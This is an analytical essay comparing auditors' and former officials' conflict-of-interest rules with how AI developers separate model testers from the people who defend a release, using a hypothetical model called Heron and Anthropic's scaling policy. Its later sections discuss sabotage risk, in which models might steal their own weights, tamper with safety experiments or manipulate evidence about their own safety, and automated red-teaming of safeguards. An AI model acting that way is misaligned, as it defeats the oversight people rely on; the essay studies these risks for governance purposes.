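Auditors can lose their objectivity without changing jobs. Section 203 of Sarbanes-Oxley bars a firm from auditing a company if the lead or reviewing partner has worked on that company's audit in each of the previous five fiscal years. The Securities and Exchange Commission first proposed that every partner on the team leave after five years and stay away for five. It kept those periods for the lead and reviewing partners but let other partners in key roles stay for seven years and return after two, according to Mondaq's *SEC Approves Adoption of Rules Implementing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*.

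Under rotation, a new partner regularly examines her predecessor's conclusions. The firm keeps the departing partner's knowledge, because she can still answer questions about other clients and train her successor.

Sarbanes-Oxley also bars an audit firm from selling certain other services to a company while auditing it, including bookkeeping, valuations, management functions, and legal or expert services unrelated to the audit. The ban on expert services is auditing's closest equivalent to a rule against a model's assessors becoming defenders of its release. Mondaq's *SEC Issues Final Rules on Auditor Independence* explains that an auditor may not serve as the client's expert witness in a lawsuit or regulatory investigation, even if the client's lawyers hire her. She may help the client's audit committee, a group of independent directors, investigate an accounting impropriety, provided she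 does not become an advocate.

By the same reasoning, Heron's red-team leader could find out for the board how an attacker got past the safeguards, but she could not act as the company's expert when the regulator asks whether those safeguards had been adequate. She would use much the same knowledge in both tasks, but in the second she would be helping the company win its case rather than helping the board learn what went wrong.

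The international code is stricter when the earlier work involved more judgment. An audit firm may not value an asset for a client that is not a public interest entity if the valuation is highly subjective and would materially affect the accounts. When law or accepted practice fixes the method, different valuers would get similar answers, so it is less risky for a firm to audit a figure it produced. For public interest entities, the code forbids any valuation that might create a self-review threat. Some of Heron's tests are also more subjective than others. Someone who judged that the remaining holes are "limited" has much more to defend later than someone who designed an automated test with a fixed pass mark.

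### Judging what you used to run

People also move from the client to the audit team. The international code bars a company's former directors, officers and influential finance staff from auditing any period in which they held those posts. If they left before the period being audited, the audit firm weighs how senior they were, how long ago they left and what they will do on the team. It may then have someone else review their work.

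The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require internal auditors, who work inside the organisation they examine, to refrain from assessing specific activities they were previously responsible for. The standards presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if she gives assurance (an independent opinion on whether something works) about an activity she was responsible for within the past twelve months. The presumption ends after twelve months, but the requirement to refrain has no time limit, so the passage of twelve months does not prove that she is objective.

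The standards are more lenient about advice. An internal auditor may advise on an activity she used to run if she first discloses the possible impairment to whoever asked for the advice. Suppose an engineer hands over Heron's safeguards at the end of February and joins the red team in March. For the next year she could explain to the team how the safeguards work and where she would attack them, but she could not sign the finding that they held. The team would still use most of what she knows, and the people who sign could test her suggestions themselves.

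Sometimes a conflict is discovered only after an audit is finished. If it affects how far people can rely on the findings, the chief auditor must discuss it with the managers concerned, the board and others affected, and decide what to do. The standards do not always require a new audit. Repeating the work would make sense for Heron if the conflicted person had chosen which attacks to try, but perhaps not if she had only checked the arithmetic.

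### A long narrow bar and a short broad one

Federal law mostly lets former officials work where they like but restricts what they may do for their new employers. Section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, makes violations a crime.

The longest bar is permanent and prohibits a former executive branch official from contacting a federal official on someone else's behalf, with the intent to influence, about a particular matter in which she took part "personally and substantially". Investigating or giving advice counts as taking part. The bar applies only if the matter involved specific parties when she worked on it and the government is a party to it or has a direct and substantial interest in it.

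A two-year bar covers matters that were pending under a former government employee's official responsibility during her last year in government, even if she never worked on them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's checklist, *Key Elements for 18 U.S.C. § 207(a)(1) and (a)(2)* (2021), lists the same elements for both bars except the last, which is personal participation for the permanent bar and official responsibility for the two-year bar.

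Senior officials, including generals and admirals, face an additional one-year bar. They may not contact the department they recently served in to seek official action for someone else, even on matters they had no part in. Cabinet secretaries and a few others must wait two years, and they may not approach top officials in other departments either.

Suppose an official in a department with hundreds of contracts negotiated one of them with a shipbuilder. She is permanently barred from lobbying the government about that contract for the shipbuilder. If she was not senior and had no responsibility for the other contracts, she may lobby about them the day after she leaves. If she was senior, the one-year bar covers all of the department's contracts, so it restricts her much more than the permanent bar does, though for less time.

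These lengths make sense if the bars address different advantages. What the official learned while negotiating the contract stays useful for as long as people argue about it, and she may always be tempted to defend her own decisions. But her influence with former colleagues probably fades as they retire or change posts. A permanent bar on all contact with the department would end many careers for little benefit, while a one-year bar on the contract she negotiated could expire before the first dispute over it.

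The permanent bar applies only to a "particular matter" that involves specific parties. The statute defines "particular matter" to include investigations, applications, contracts, claims and even rulemaking, but the requirement of specific parties usually excludes general regulations, as Model Rule 1.11 does for former government lawyers. If Heron's developer copied the permanent bar, a tester could never argue for Heron's release but could argue for the company's general approach to safeguards. Without the requirement of specific parties, the rule might keep her out of nearly every discussion of safety policy.

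Section 207 also separates testimony from advocacy. A former official may testify under oath, but if the permanent bar applies to her in a matter, she needs a court order to serve as an expert witness in it for anyone except the government. Another exception lets former officials supply purely scientific or technological information under procedures the agency accepts. Under similar rules, Heron's tester could give a regulator her logs and explain them, but could not give an opinion as the company's expert.

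### Stepping aside during job talks

Section 207 begins to apply when an official leaves, but she may start to favour a future employer well before then. Section 208, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (U.S. Code, 2009), therefore covers officials still in office. It bars an official from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter if she knows that it affects the financial interests of certain people or organisations, including anyone she is negotiating a job with or has arranged to work for. The Office of Government Ethics explains in *18 U.S.C. § 208* that the matter must have a close causal link to the financial interest.

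A "particular matter" under Section 208 does not have to involve specific parties, so the section can apply to a general regulation that would cost an official's prospective employer money. In the late 1980s Congress narrowed the phrase to matters "involving specific parties" for staff of the Interior Department and the Indian Health Service, but it repealed that definition in 1989.

Officials have to step aside only once they start negotiating for a job, but they can hope for one long before that. Section 208 already applied to the patent examiners who favoured their future employers, because they were federal employees. The law evidently did not eliminate the favouritism, perhaps because much of it occurred before any job talks.

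### How a screen works

Suppose the author of Heron's risk report joins a group that tests many models and is about to retest Heron after an incident. The company wants him in the group but not involved in the retest, so it screens him from that work.

Before he starts, the head of the group notifies everyone on the retest of the screen and tells the board how it works. He promises in writing not to ask about the retest. If he has already read the plan or argued about it, even informally, the notice comes too late and the company may have to give the retest to another group.

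Next, the company blocks his access to the files, test accounts and chat channels, and checks shared drives where copies may remain. It also logs attempts to open them. Blocking access is the easiest part of the screen for an outsider to verify.

His pay must not depend on the result. He may keep his ordinary salary, as a screened lawyer does, but a bonus for getting the model back on sale would defeat the screen's purpose. The Institute of Internal Auditors also warns against judging auditors by the number of problems they find. A bonus for each new flaw in Heron could lead testers to report trivial ones.

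Finally, he and the head of the group certify that they kept to the screen. Model Rule 1.10 requires such certificates from the screened lawyer and a partner in the firm when the screen ends, and at reasonable intervals before then if the former client asks in writing. A certificate gives people a reason to remember the rule and makes a false statement easier to punish. But it is weak evidence that no private conversation took place, because usually only the people who took part in one could contradict it.

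A screen would not help if Heron's developer had nobody else competent to run the retest. The author would then have to take part, and the company would have to disclose his role and get an outsider to review his work.

### An offer in June

Suppose the lead partner at an audit firm finishes auditing a listed American company in March 2026. The company files its annual report on 31 March and offers her the post of finance chief in June.

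The auditor has to tell her firm before she negotiates a job with a client, because the international code requires audit firms to have their staff report such talks. The firm should take her off the client's work and have someone else review the important judgments she made. That review would be much more urgent if the client had hinted at the job in February, while she was still deciding whether to accept its accounts.

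If she starts as finance chief in July, section 206 bars her old firm from continuing the new audit, which began on 1 April, because she worked on the company's audit in the year before that date. Either the company finds a new audit firm or she postpones the move.

FindLaw's *Recent Rulemaking Activity by the Securities and Exchange Commission* calculates the delay using similar dates. An auditor who worked on a client's audit before 31 March 2003 could not take a financial oversight post at that client until 1 April 2004 without compromising her firm's independence. By the same calculation, the partner in this example would have to wait until 1 April 2027, assuming the company files its next report on 31 March.

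That date is right only if she really stopped in March. If she helped review the company's first-quarter accounts in May, she also worked in the audit period that runs from April 2026 to March 2027. She would then have to wait out the whole next period and could not start until April 2028. A few days of work would have delayed her by a year, which gives her and the firm a good reason to make sure she stops completely.

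The international code leads to nearly the same date. The company would have to issue its 2026 accounts, probably in March 2027, after an audit in which she played no part. Her firm would also have to settle what it owes her so that she no longer has a stake in its success.

The other two auditing rules do not delay the appointment. Section 203 limits how long she could continue as lead partner if she turned the job down. The internal-audit standard would apply only if she later moved from finance chief to the company's internal audit department. She would then normally have to wait twelve months before giving assurance on the activities she had run.

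Sections 207 and 208 would not apply to her, because she has never worked for the government. Suppose instead that she audits military contractors for a federal agency, finishes auditing a shipbuilder in March and receives the same offer from the shipbuilder in June. Once she begins negotiating, section 208 requires her to stop work on any particular matter that affects the company's finances, unless she has a waiver.

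She could then resign and become the shipbuilder's finance chief the next day. Under section 207, she could never try to influence the government on the shipbuilder's behalf about the audit she did in March. For two years, she could not do so about other audits of the shipbuilder that were pending under her responsibility in her last year. If she had been senior enough, she also could not contact her old agency to seek official action on anything for a year.

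Private auditors must wait before taking a job with a company they audited, while federal officials can take a new job immediately but may not speak to the government on their employer's behalf about certain subjects. The limit on speaking burdens the new employer less than a waiting period would, because the employer gets the official's general expertise at once. But it is also a weaker safeguard, because the official can still tell new colleagues what to say.

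### Objections and replies

Many people object that such bars drive away talent, and the federal payroll study partly supports this. Section 207 bars contacts, not employment, and its broad one-year bar applies only to senior staff. The Office of Government Ethics may also lift that bar for certain positions if it makes recruiting unduly difficult and lifting it would not create a potential for undue influence. These limits probably reduce the deterrent, but they don't eliminate it for someone whose main value to an employer is her ability to deal with regulators.

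Waivers create the opposite risk, because a rule that managers can easily lift may have little effect. To get a waiver under section 208, an official discloses her interest to the person who appoints her and gets a written decision in advance that the interest is too small to affect her work. That person may badly want her to continue. The public sees the waiver only on request, and the agency may withhold exempt information.

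Section 207 contains a stricter model for waivers. The President may waive its restrictions for certain officials returning to the government-owned, contractor-run organisation they came from, such as a national laboratory. He must certify in writing that the waiver is in the public interest and that the government critically needs the person, and he may not delegate the decision. No more than 25 current employees may hold such waivers at once. A waiver takes effect only when the Federal Register publishes the person's name and the reasons for the waiver. For two years, the official must then report every six months on what she did that the law would otherwise forbid, or lose the waiver.

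Few companies would need all of this. A cap on exceptions and a published reason for each would probably help most, because managers would have to choose which exceptions they needed and explain them to people outside the project.

The hardest objection to answer is that former officials can still exert influence behind the scenes. The main bars in section 207 cover only communications and appearances, so a former official can generally draft a letter for a colleague to sign or prepare the colleague for a meeting. Congress closed this gap in a few places with one-year bans. Former senior officials may not "aid or advise" foreign governments in order to influence federal decisions. People who took part in trade or treaty talks may not use certain confidential information to advise others on those talks. Company employees who return from a temporary assignment at an agency may not help represent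 anyone over a contract with that agency.

Congress may have left private advice unrestricted elsewhere because it is harder to detect than a meeting or letter, which leaves a record. Section 206 of Sarbanes-Oxley avoids this problem by restricting which post a person can hold. The post is public, and the restriction covers whatever work she would do in it. A rule for Heron would have to choose between these approaches. If it barred the red-team leader only from speaking to the regulator, she could still write the whole safeguards chapter and have a colleague present it.

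### The rules by direction, length and scope

| Rule | Direction | Length | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 206 | Auditor to a top post at the client | A year before the audit begins; in practice at least one full audit period | The firm loses the audit; the person may take the job |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 203, and the commission's rules | Audit partner to another year on the same audit | Five years on and five off for lead and reviewing partners; seven on and two off for others in key roles | One client |
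| Sarbanes-Oxley ban on other services | Audit firm to the client's expert, lawyer, bookkeeper or manager | While the firm audits the client | Listed services to that client |
| International code, client to auditor | Director, officer or influential finance employee to audit team | Any period covered by the audit report in which the person served | One client; earlier service calls for a case-by-case judgment |
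| International code, auditor to client | Key audit partner to a senior post at a public interest entity | Until the client issues accounts for at least twelve months, audited without the partner | One client; the firm must also cut its financial ties |
| Internal-audit standard 2.2 | Person responsible for an activity to its auditor | Presumption of impairment for twelve months | Assurance on that activity; advice needs only disclosure |
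| 18 U.S.C. 207(a)(1) | Official to representative of someone else | Permanent | Contacts about one matter with specific parties in which the official took part |
| 18 U.S.C. 207(a)(2) | Official to representative of someone else | Two years | Contacts about matters with specific parties under the official's responsibility in the last year |
| 18 U.S.C. 207(c) | Senior official to representative of someone else | One year | Contacts with the former department seeking official action on any matter |
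| 18 U.S.C. 207(d) | Very senior official to representative of someone else | Two years | The same, plus contacts with top officials across the executive branch |
| 18 U.S.C. 208 | Serving official to prospective employee | While negotiations or an arrangement last | Official work on any particular matter affecting that employer's finances, unless waived |

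## Checking the separation inside AI developers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published procedure for judging the dangers of its models, has no rule like those that bind auditors and military lawyers. Nothing in version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, stops a person who tested a model from later defending it. Under the policy, an assessor may write the case for release, argue it before a regulator and then test the next model.

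The published policy assigns both testing the models and drafting the risk report to the same group of internal experts. It allows one person to do both but doesn't require it, since one expert could run the tests while another wrote the chapter. Only a record of who did each task and when would show how often the same person does both.

### From the first draft to the decision

Once the experts have a draft, Anthropic collects feedback from inside the company on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders as well. The policy does not specify which employees give this feedback or whether they can include people who ran some of the tests.

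The draft and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it affects the company's plans. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some directors.

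The directors therefore see the objections only after the decision. In weapons testing, by contrast, Congress's defence committees must have the tester's report before the Pentagon starts full production. Under Anthropic's procedure, a director convinced by an objection would have to get the company to reverse its decision, which is harder than getting it to wait.

The one exception concerns the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models would create much of the same risk anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role is "major", although the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on interpretation in general. The drafters also have some influence, because the decision stays with the two executives if the drafters rest the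 case mainly on the strength of the safeguards and mention competitors only in passing.

Anthropic also doesn't write a full report for each release. It publishes one every three to six months, covering all the models it has made public and certain models that only its employees use. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. The policy describes feedback and approval steps for the full reports but none for these separate analyses. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve the relevant deployment decisions.

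This schedule makes it hard to say what counts as one matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, dated August 2026, lists Mythos 5, an unnamed "Model 2" and a section on other models in its table of contents. If the whole report counted as one matter, someone who spent a day testing Model 2 could not defend Mythos 5. If each model counted as a separate matter, she could defend Mythos 5 even in a chapter on monitoring that applies to both.

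Each report must also discuss how the company decided to put certain models into internal use since the previous report, and whether those decisions still appear reasonable. The experts who supplied the evidence for a decision may also write the review of it. Under internal-audit standards, an auditor in this position would be presumed to lack objectivity.

### One officer with many duties

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included the post of Responsible Scaling Officer since its first version in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under version 3.4, the officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and oversees its implementation, including whether it gets enough resources. The same person approves development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, and receives employees' reports that the company has broken it.

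The last duty fits badly with the others. Suppose an engineer at Heron's developer believes the company released the model without the internal feedback its policy requires. If the company copied Anthropic's arrangement, she could report this to the officer who approved the release. He would then investigate whether his own approval had followed the rule, which he would also have the authority to interpret.

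Anthropic has addressed part of this problem. Employees may report anonymously and must have a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, the choices must include a board member. The board also gets a quarterly update on all reports of possible violations, whether or not the investigation confirmed them. This update may be the most useful provision, because it makes it harder for an officer to dismiss a complaint without the board hearing of it. In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) also announced a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help people who are unsure and don't want to accuse anyone.

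These channels are for complaints that someone broke the policy. A red-team leader who thinks everyone followed the procedure but reached the wrong answer has no violation to report. She can object at the feedback stage, and her objection will eventually reach the board, but the policy gives her no way to appeal the decision. She could go public, since Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns, but she would still have to keep much of the evidence confidential.

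Anthropic shares each unredacted report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Until July 2026, it had promised all of those staff the unredacted version. It attributed the change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. Employees who read the reports can notice a bad argument, but the policy doesn't give any of them the power to delay a release.

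About once a year, an outside reviewer also checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedural commitments, but not whether the decisions were right. This kind of review would work well for checking compliance with an incompatibility rule, but there is currently no such rule.

Anthropic has sometimes published its own failures. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Weak techniques matter more than a short delay, because they can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic concluded that all the lapses it had found posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for disclosing them, but it was judging the seriousness of its own mistakes.

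In practice the officer has also held other senior posts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and then chief technology officer, did the job until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded him. People this senior can get a release delayed, which a junior compliance officer might not manage, but they also helped build the company whose releases they were approving.

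### A team that reviews the case for safety

Anthropic has an internal group whose work comes closer to a separation of roles than anything in its policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers sabotage, the risk that a model might act on its own against people's wishes and so contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low but not completely negligible. It dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when work on the report began.

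The report has four authors, and two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed it for the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the team as independent and says it had access to all the same information. The team checked the facts, redid much of the analysis and wrote what amounted to a critique. The reviewers agreed with the conclusion but doubted some of the evidence and arguments.

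Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism. They thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but published the report and the review together without waiting for consensus. This was probably the right choice, because readers can compare the two documents and see where people with the same evidence disagreed, which a single agreed text would have hidden.

Because the company named everyone, outsiders can also see that no one both wrote the report and signed the review. They can't see who ran which tests, so they don't know whether the reviewers were judging some of their own earlier work. The two groups also weren't entirely separate, because the report went through several rounds of revision in cooperation with the stress-testing team and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the report from outside. Revision improves a report, but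 a reviewer who has suggested a paragraph and seen it adopted becomes less likely to criticise it in the final review. Auditors face the same problem when they advise a client on its accounts and then audit them.

The agreement between authors and reviewers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because no release depended on it. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and the report followed in late October. Anthropic (2025) stated in the report that the model had not reached the capability level at which the company's policy would have required such a case. A reviewer can be frank more easily when no launch depends on her approval, but she also has less reason to look for a flaw that would have stopped one.

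The stress-testing team continued its reviews after the trial. METR (2025) had received an unredacted draft of the internal review of the trial report, and METR (2026) received a draft of the team's review of the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on a draft internal review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The team could read the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report, and it had the same access for a later model, Mythos Preview.

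Giving the internal critique to an outside reviewer is a simple and effective safeguard. She can see where informed employees had doubts and ask why if the final report doesn't address them. Knowing that someone besides their employer will read the critique could also make the internal reviewers bolder, or more careful about what they put in a draft.

But the internal feedback that the policy requires does not have to come from this team. Anthropic could dissolve the team, ask a few other experts for comments and still comply. The team's independence depends on managers' choices, as the Pentagon's testing office found when the Secretary cut its staff. Team members may also want to join the group that writes the reports one day, and the policy does not bar such a move.

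### The case for letting testers write the report

Bowman's account of the trial also contains the best argument for letting assessors draft. The work took about six months, and the team spent most of the later months gathering information. For each strange thing the model might do, they had to find out who would see it, whom that person would tell, which alarms would go off and how fast anyone would respond. Bowman said this meant talking to hundreds of people.

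The answers were often too detailed for a summary. The authors had identified nine ways a model's action could lead to a catastrophe, such as stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or tampering with safety experiments. A problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking turned out to matter for two or three of the nine. A writer who received only the test results would probably not have known to ask about file permissions.

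The people gathering the evidence also abandoned their plan to show separately that the model was too weak to do serious harm, that it would not try to, and that the company would catch it if it tried. The first claim had become doubtful, because without monitoring the model could already do what Bowman called "a lot of quite scary things". They could nearly establish the second, but could not rule out rare failures in which the model departed from its usual character. The third required monitoring that neither Anthropic nor its competitors had fully in place. So they defended a few dozen smaller claims and used them to argue about each of the nine dangers in turn.

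A professional advocate given the original three-part plan might well have kept it, since it is easy to explain and sounds reassuring. This is only one case, and a careful outsider might have reached the same conclusion. But it shows that knowing the evidence can make a release defender more cautious, a possibility that the studies of bargainers and auditors did not test.

Using separate writers could also slow the reports down. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months, and each must describe the company's models as of a date no more than thirty days before publication. A separate writer who needed three weeks to understand the testers' work would use up most of those thirty days. Bowman expected later reports to take much less than six months, mainly because his team could reuse its earlier work. A new group of writers for each report would lose that advantage.

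Testers also have good reason to care about the caveats. The August 2026 report has a section on its limitations, including the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and notice tests more often than it thinks. Its main claims carry careful labels such as "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "low". A person who ran the experiments knows why she chose "somewhat unlikely", but an editor who didn't run them may shorten it to "unlikely" because it reads better, which makes the claim stronger without any new evidence.

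However, that report's table of contents includes the claim that its "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has thought of the dangers that matter. If the experts who listed the dangers also write this chapter, the self-review threat is greatest and their knowledge helps least, because the chapter is about what they may have overlooked.

Anthropic's policy already lists the evidence in a risk report separately from the judgment, which suggests a way to reduce this problem. Testers could write up the evidence and its caveats, and someone else could write the judgment. The company would keep most of the accuracy and speed, and the testers would not have to argue for the release.

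The need for a second author grows as the tests become less decisive. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but differed in finding it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The accountants' code is stricter about highly subjective valuations for similar reasons.

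### Automated attackers and reviewers

The rules in other professions assume that assessors are people, who have careers and reputations to protect. Anthropic is giving part of the work to software. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated red-teaming system. The company compared the system with bounties run between April and September on the filters that block help with biological weapons.

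The engineers who build and tune an automated red team choose which attacks it tries, how long it runs and what counts as a success. Concern about their next job or a wish to please a future manager may influence those choices, even though the system itself has no such motives. If Heron's developer used an automated red team, a rule on changing roles would have to cover the people who designed it, including anyone who never carried out an attack by hand.

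Someone also has to judge the comparison with the bug bounty. Under Anthropic's goal, the company assesses its own success in a report on whether its findings were more substantial overall than the outsiders' findings. "More substantial" is partly a matter of opinion, because one attack that works on everything may matter as much as fifty that each work once. The engineers who built the system are best able to make this comparison, but they also have the most to gain from a favourable result.

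The August 2026 report also includes a section in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the misalignment assessment. The review costs little and may catch errors that tired employees miss. But the assessment is about whether models of that family might secretly act against their developer, so relying on one of them for reassurance would be circular. Anthropic recognises a related risk in its recommendations to the industry. Once AI systems can automate most AI research, it wants developers to consider that the systems may have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. Until someone can rule that out, a model's criticism of the report is more useful than its approval, because people can check each criticism.

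### An unpublished rule

Anthropic may have an unpublished rule separating the two roles, or may keep them separate without a rule. A head of department may have told the stress-testing team that its members will never write a risk report, or the team may avoid the overlap because its members dislike it. The separate names on the trial report could reflect an unwritten rule, or the two teams may just have had different work that summer. Anthropic's policy doesn't show whether other developers have rules of their own, published or not.

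Whether a rule needs to be published depends on its purpose. If it is meant to stop testers from expecting to defend a model, an internal memo could work, provided the rule is firm enough for the testers to believe it. But for the rule to help a regulator trust a tester's statement, the regulator has to know about it and be able to check that the company keeps it. An unpublished rule can therefore improve the tests without making outsiders any more confident in them.

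A rule would also have to deal with senior people, whose roles are harder to separate. In November 2026 METR published a separate analysis of how fast Anthropic was developing its models, after the company had removed many details. McCandlish, the former Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the removals the same day. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he introduced himself as a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others develop AI faster.

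His argument is reasonable, and he was defending redactions rather than the release of a model. His post still shows how easily a person in charge of safety can end up making the public case. Readers are likely to give his opinion extra weight because of his job, much as a regulator would with Heron's red-team leader. The published policy would have allowed him to write the same post even if he had personally tested the models.

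Chief executives combine roles even more openly. Anthropic's chief executive approves the risk reports and speaks for the company in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that legislation require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and presented his company's voluntary steps, including its work with embedded evaluators, as showing that it believes in those principles. No company could stop its chief executive from explaining its decisions, and few people would want it to. Everyone knows that he speaks for the company, so his two roles mislead nobody. A tester's change of role is easier to overlook, which is one reason to start with testers when drafting a rule.

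### Committees and internal auditors

Other developers have put committees between the testers and the decision-maker. Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, internal councils also review the company's plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities.

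A review committee lets someone other than the drafters say no. It helps less if its members manage the drafters or wrote part of the report. OpenAI's 2025 arrangement gives the board clear power to reverse a decision, which is a stronger check than hearing about it afterwards, but the directors still have to learn that something is wrong. In a company that ships models every few weeks, they will probably learn it from the executives whose decision they are supposed to question.

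*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposed a permanent team that would assess how the company handles risk and report directly to the board, giving directors their own source of information. The team could find practices that don't work, correct overly optimistic accounts from management, and give whistleblowers someone to approach. Schuett acknowledged that internal audit costs money and slows work down, that its success depends on the ability and courage of the people in it, and that there is little empirical evidence that it delivers these benefits.

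The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a similar idea in its safety chapter. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The July 2025 text divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts: oversight by the board or a similar body, ownership by the managers who run the work, support and monitoring by someone such as a chief risk officer, and assurance by someone such as a head of internal audit. The people who do the monitoring cannot also run core business activities that could create the risk, such as research or product development.

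This is an incompatibility rule, but it covers only posts that a person holds at the same time. It would keep the head of research from also being chief risk officer, but it would not keep a tester from defending a model a month after testing it. It is unclear how the rule would treat a post like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who both monitors compliance and approves releases, since the Code gives those tasks to different people. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

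A developer that wants an internal auditor can hire its own, share one with other companies or pay an outside firm. Each choice creates a different conflict. An auditor on the staff of Heron's developer could attend meetings, read the chat channels and learn within a day that the engineers had closed only nine of the eleven holes. But she would work in a small company where the people she criticises may decide a few months later whether to promote her.

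A team shared by several developers would depend less on any one employer, and three small developers might together afford a specialist whom none could pay alone. But the team's members would know about one company's safeguards while working inside its competitors. Courts developed their test for side-switching experts to deal with this kind of conflict. The companies would probably respond to the risk by showing the team less. The team would also have to decide whose release to examine first when two developers planned to launch in the same week.

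An outside firm can replace an auditor who has a conflict, as accounting firms do when they rotate partners. It has seen how other industries fail, and its staff don't need a promotion from Heron's developer. But it does need the contract renewed, and it may hope to sell the company other services, the arrangement associated with higher ratings in India. Its auditors might also need weeks to understand a monitoring system that an employee already knows. They would hardly need that knowledge to check whether anyone who tested Heron also defended it, since they would only be comparing two lists. An auditor who knows the system would be better at judging whether the red team had enough time, or whether someone had quietly ruled out its best attack.

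## Checking the independence of outside evaluators

An outside evaluator doesn't report to the executive whose release she is examining, but other ties to his company can affect her independence, even if the company pays her nothing. She may need its permission to see the model and to publish what she finds, and she may hope to work there one day.

METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage reports, is funded by donations. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for assessing risks, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of a model. *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, an article on the Argentine news site El Destape, adds that METR says it refuses money from the companies it evaluates and from their employees. METR reported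 in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months. Judged only by who pays it, METR looks more independent than an accounting firm, which is paid by the companies it audits, and METR's critics mostly raise other concerns.

### What the current rules cover

Section 3.6.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy rules out external reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to it. It does not bar former or future employees, so someone who left Anthropic last month, or is about to join, could serve as a reviewer without breaking its express terms.

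Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) lists expertise and independence as the qualities the company looks for in evaluators to whom it gives deeper access. Expertise includes an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong. To be independent, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. In practice the two criteria conflict, because a developer is one of the best places to learn how evaluations go wrong.

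A month earlier, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that evaluate AI or work on how to evaluate it, had set out its own conditions in an open letter signed by more than a hundred people. Under the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a developer should not own or govern the organisations it embeds, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings. These conditions apply to organisations and do not limit where an individual evaluator may have worked before or may work next.

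The Forum's longer standard, AEF-1, does cover individuals. Its employment question is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", as quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Bak-Coleman objects that someone who resigned last week, just finished a consulting job or has a job offer can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually cover a longer period. At *PNAS*, for example, competing interests are relevant if they arose in the 48 months before submission.

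He is right about that question, but AEF-1 also has a general condition that evaluators clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. That condition covers talks about a job, even though the checklist has no question about them. The missing question still matters because people are poor at noticing their own bias, as the forensic experts were, and an evaluator who has answered every question on a long form may feel that she has disclosed everything.

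METR's conflict policy, as quoted in Bak-Coleman (2026), *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, has staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read all of it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is close to the accountants' test of what a reasonable and informed outsider would think. It can catch conflicts that nobody thought to list, including job talks, old friendships and a spouse's shares. However, METR applies the test to itself, and its staff have to guess how much an outsider would mind something that may seem normal to them.

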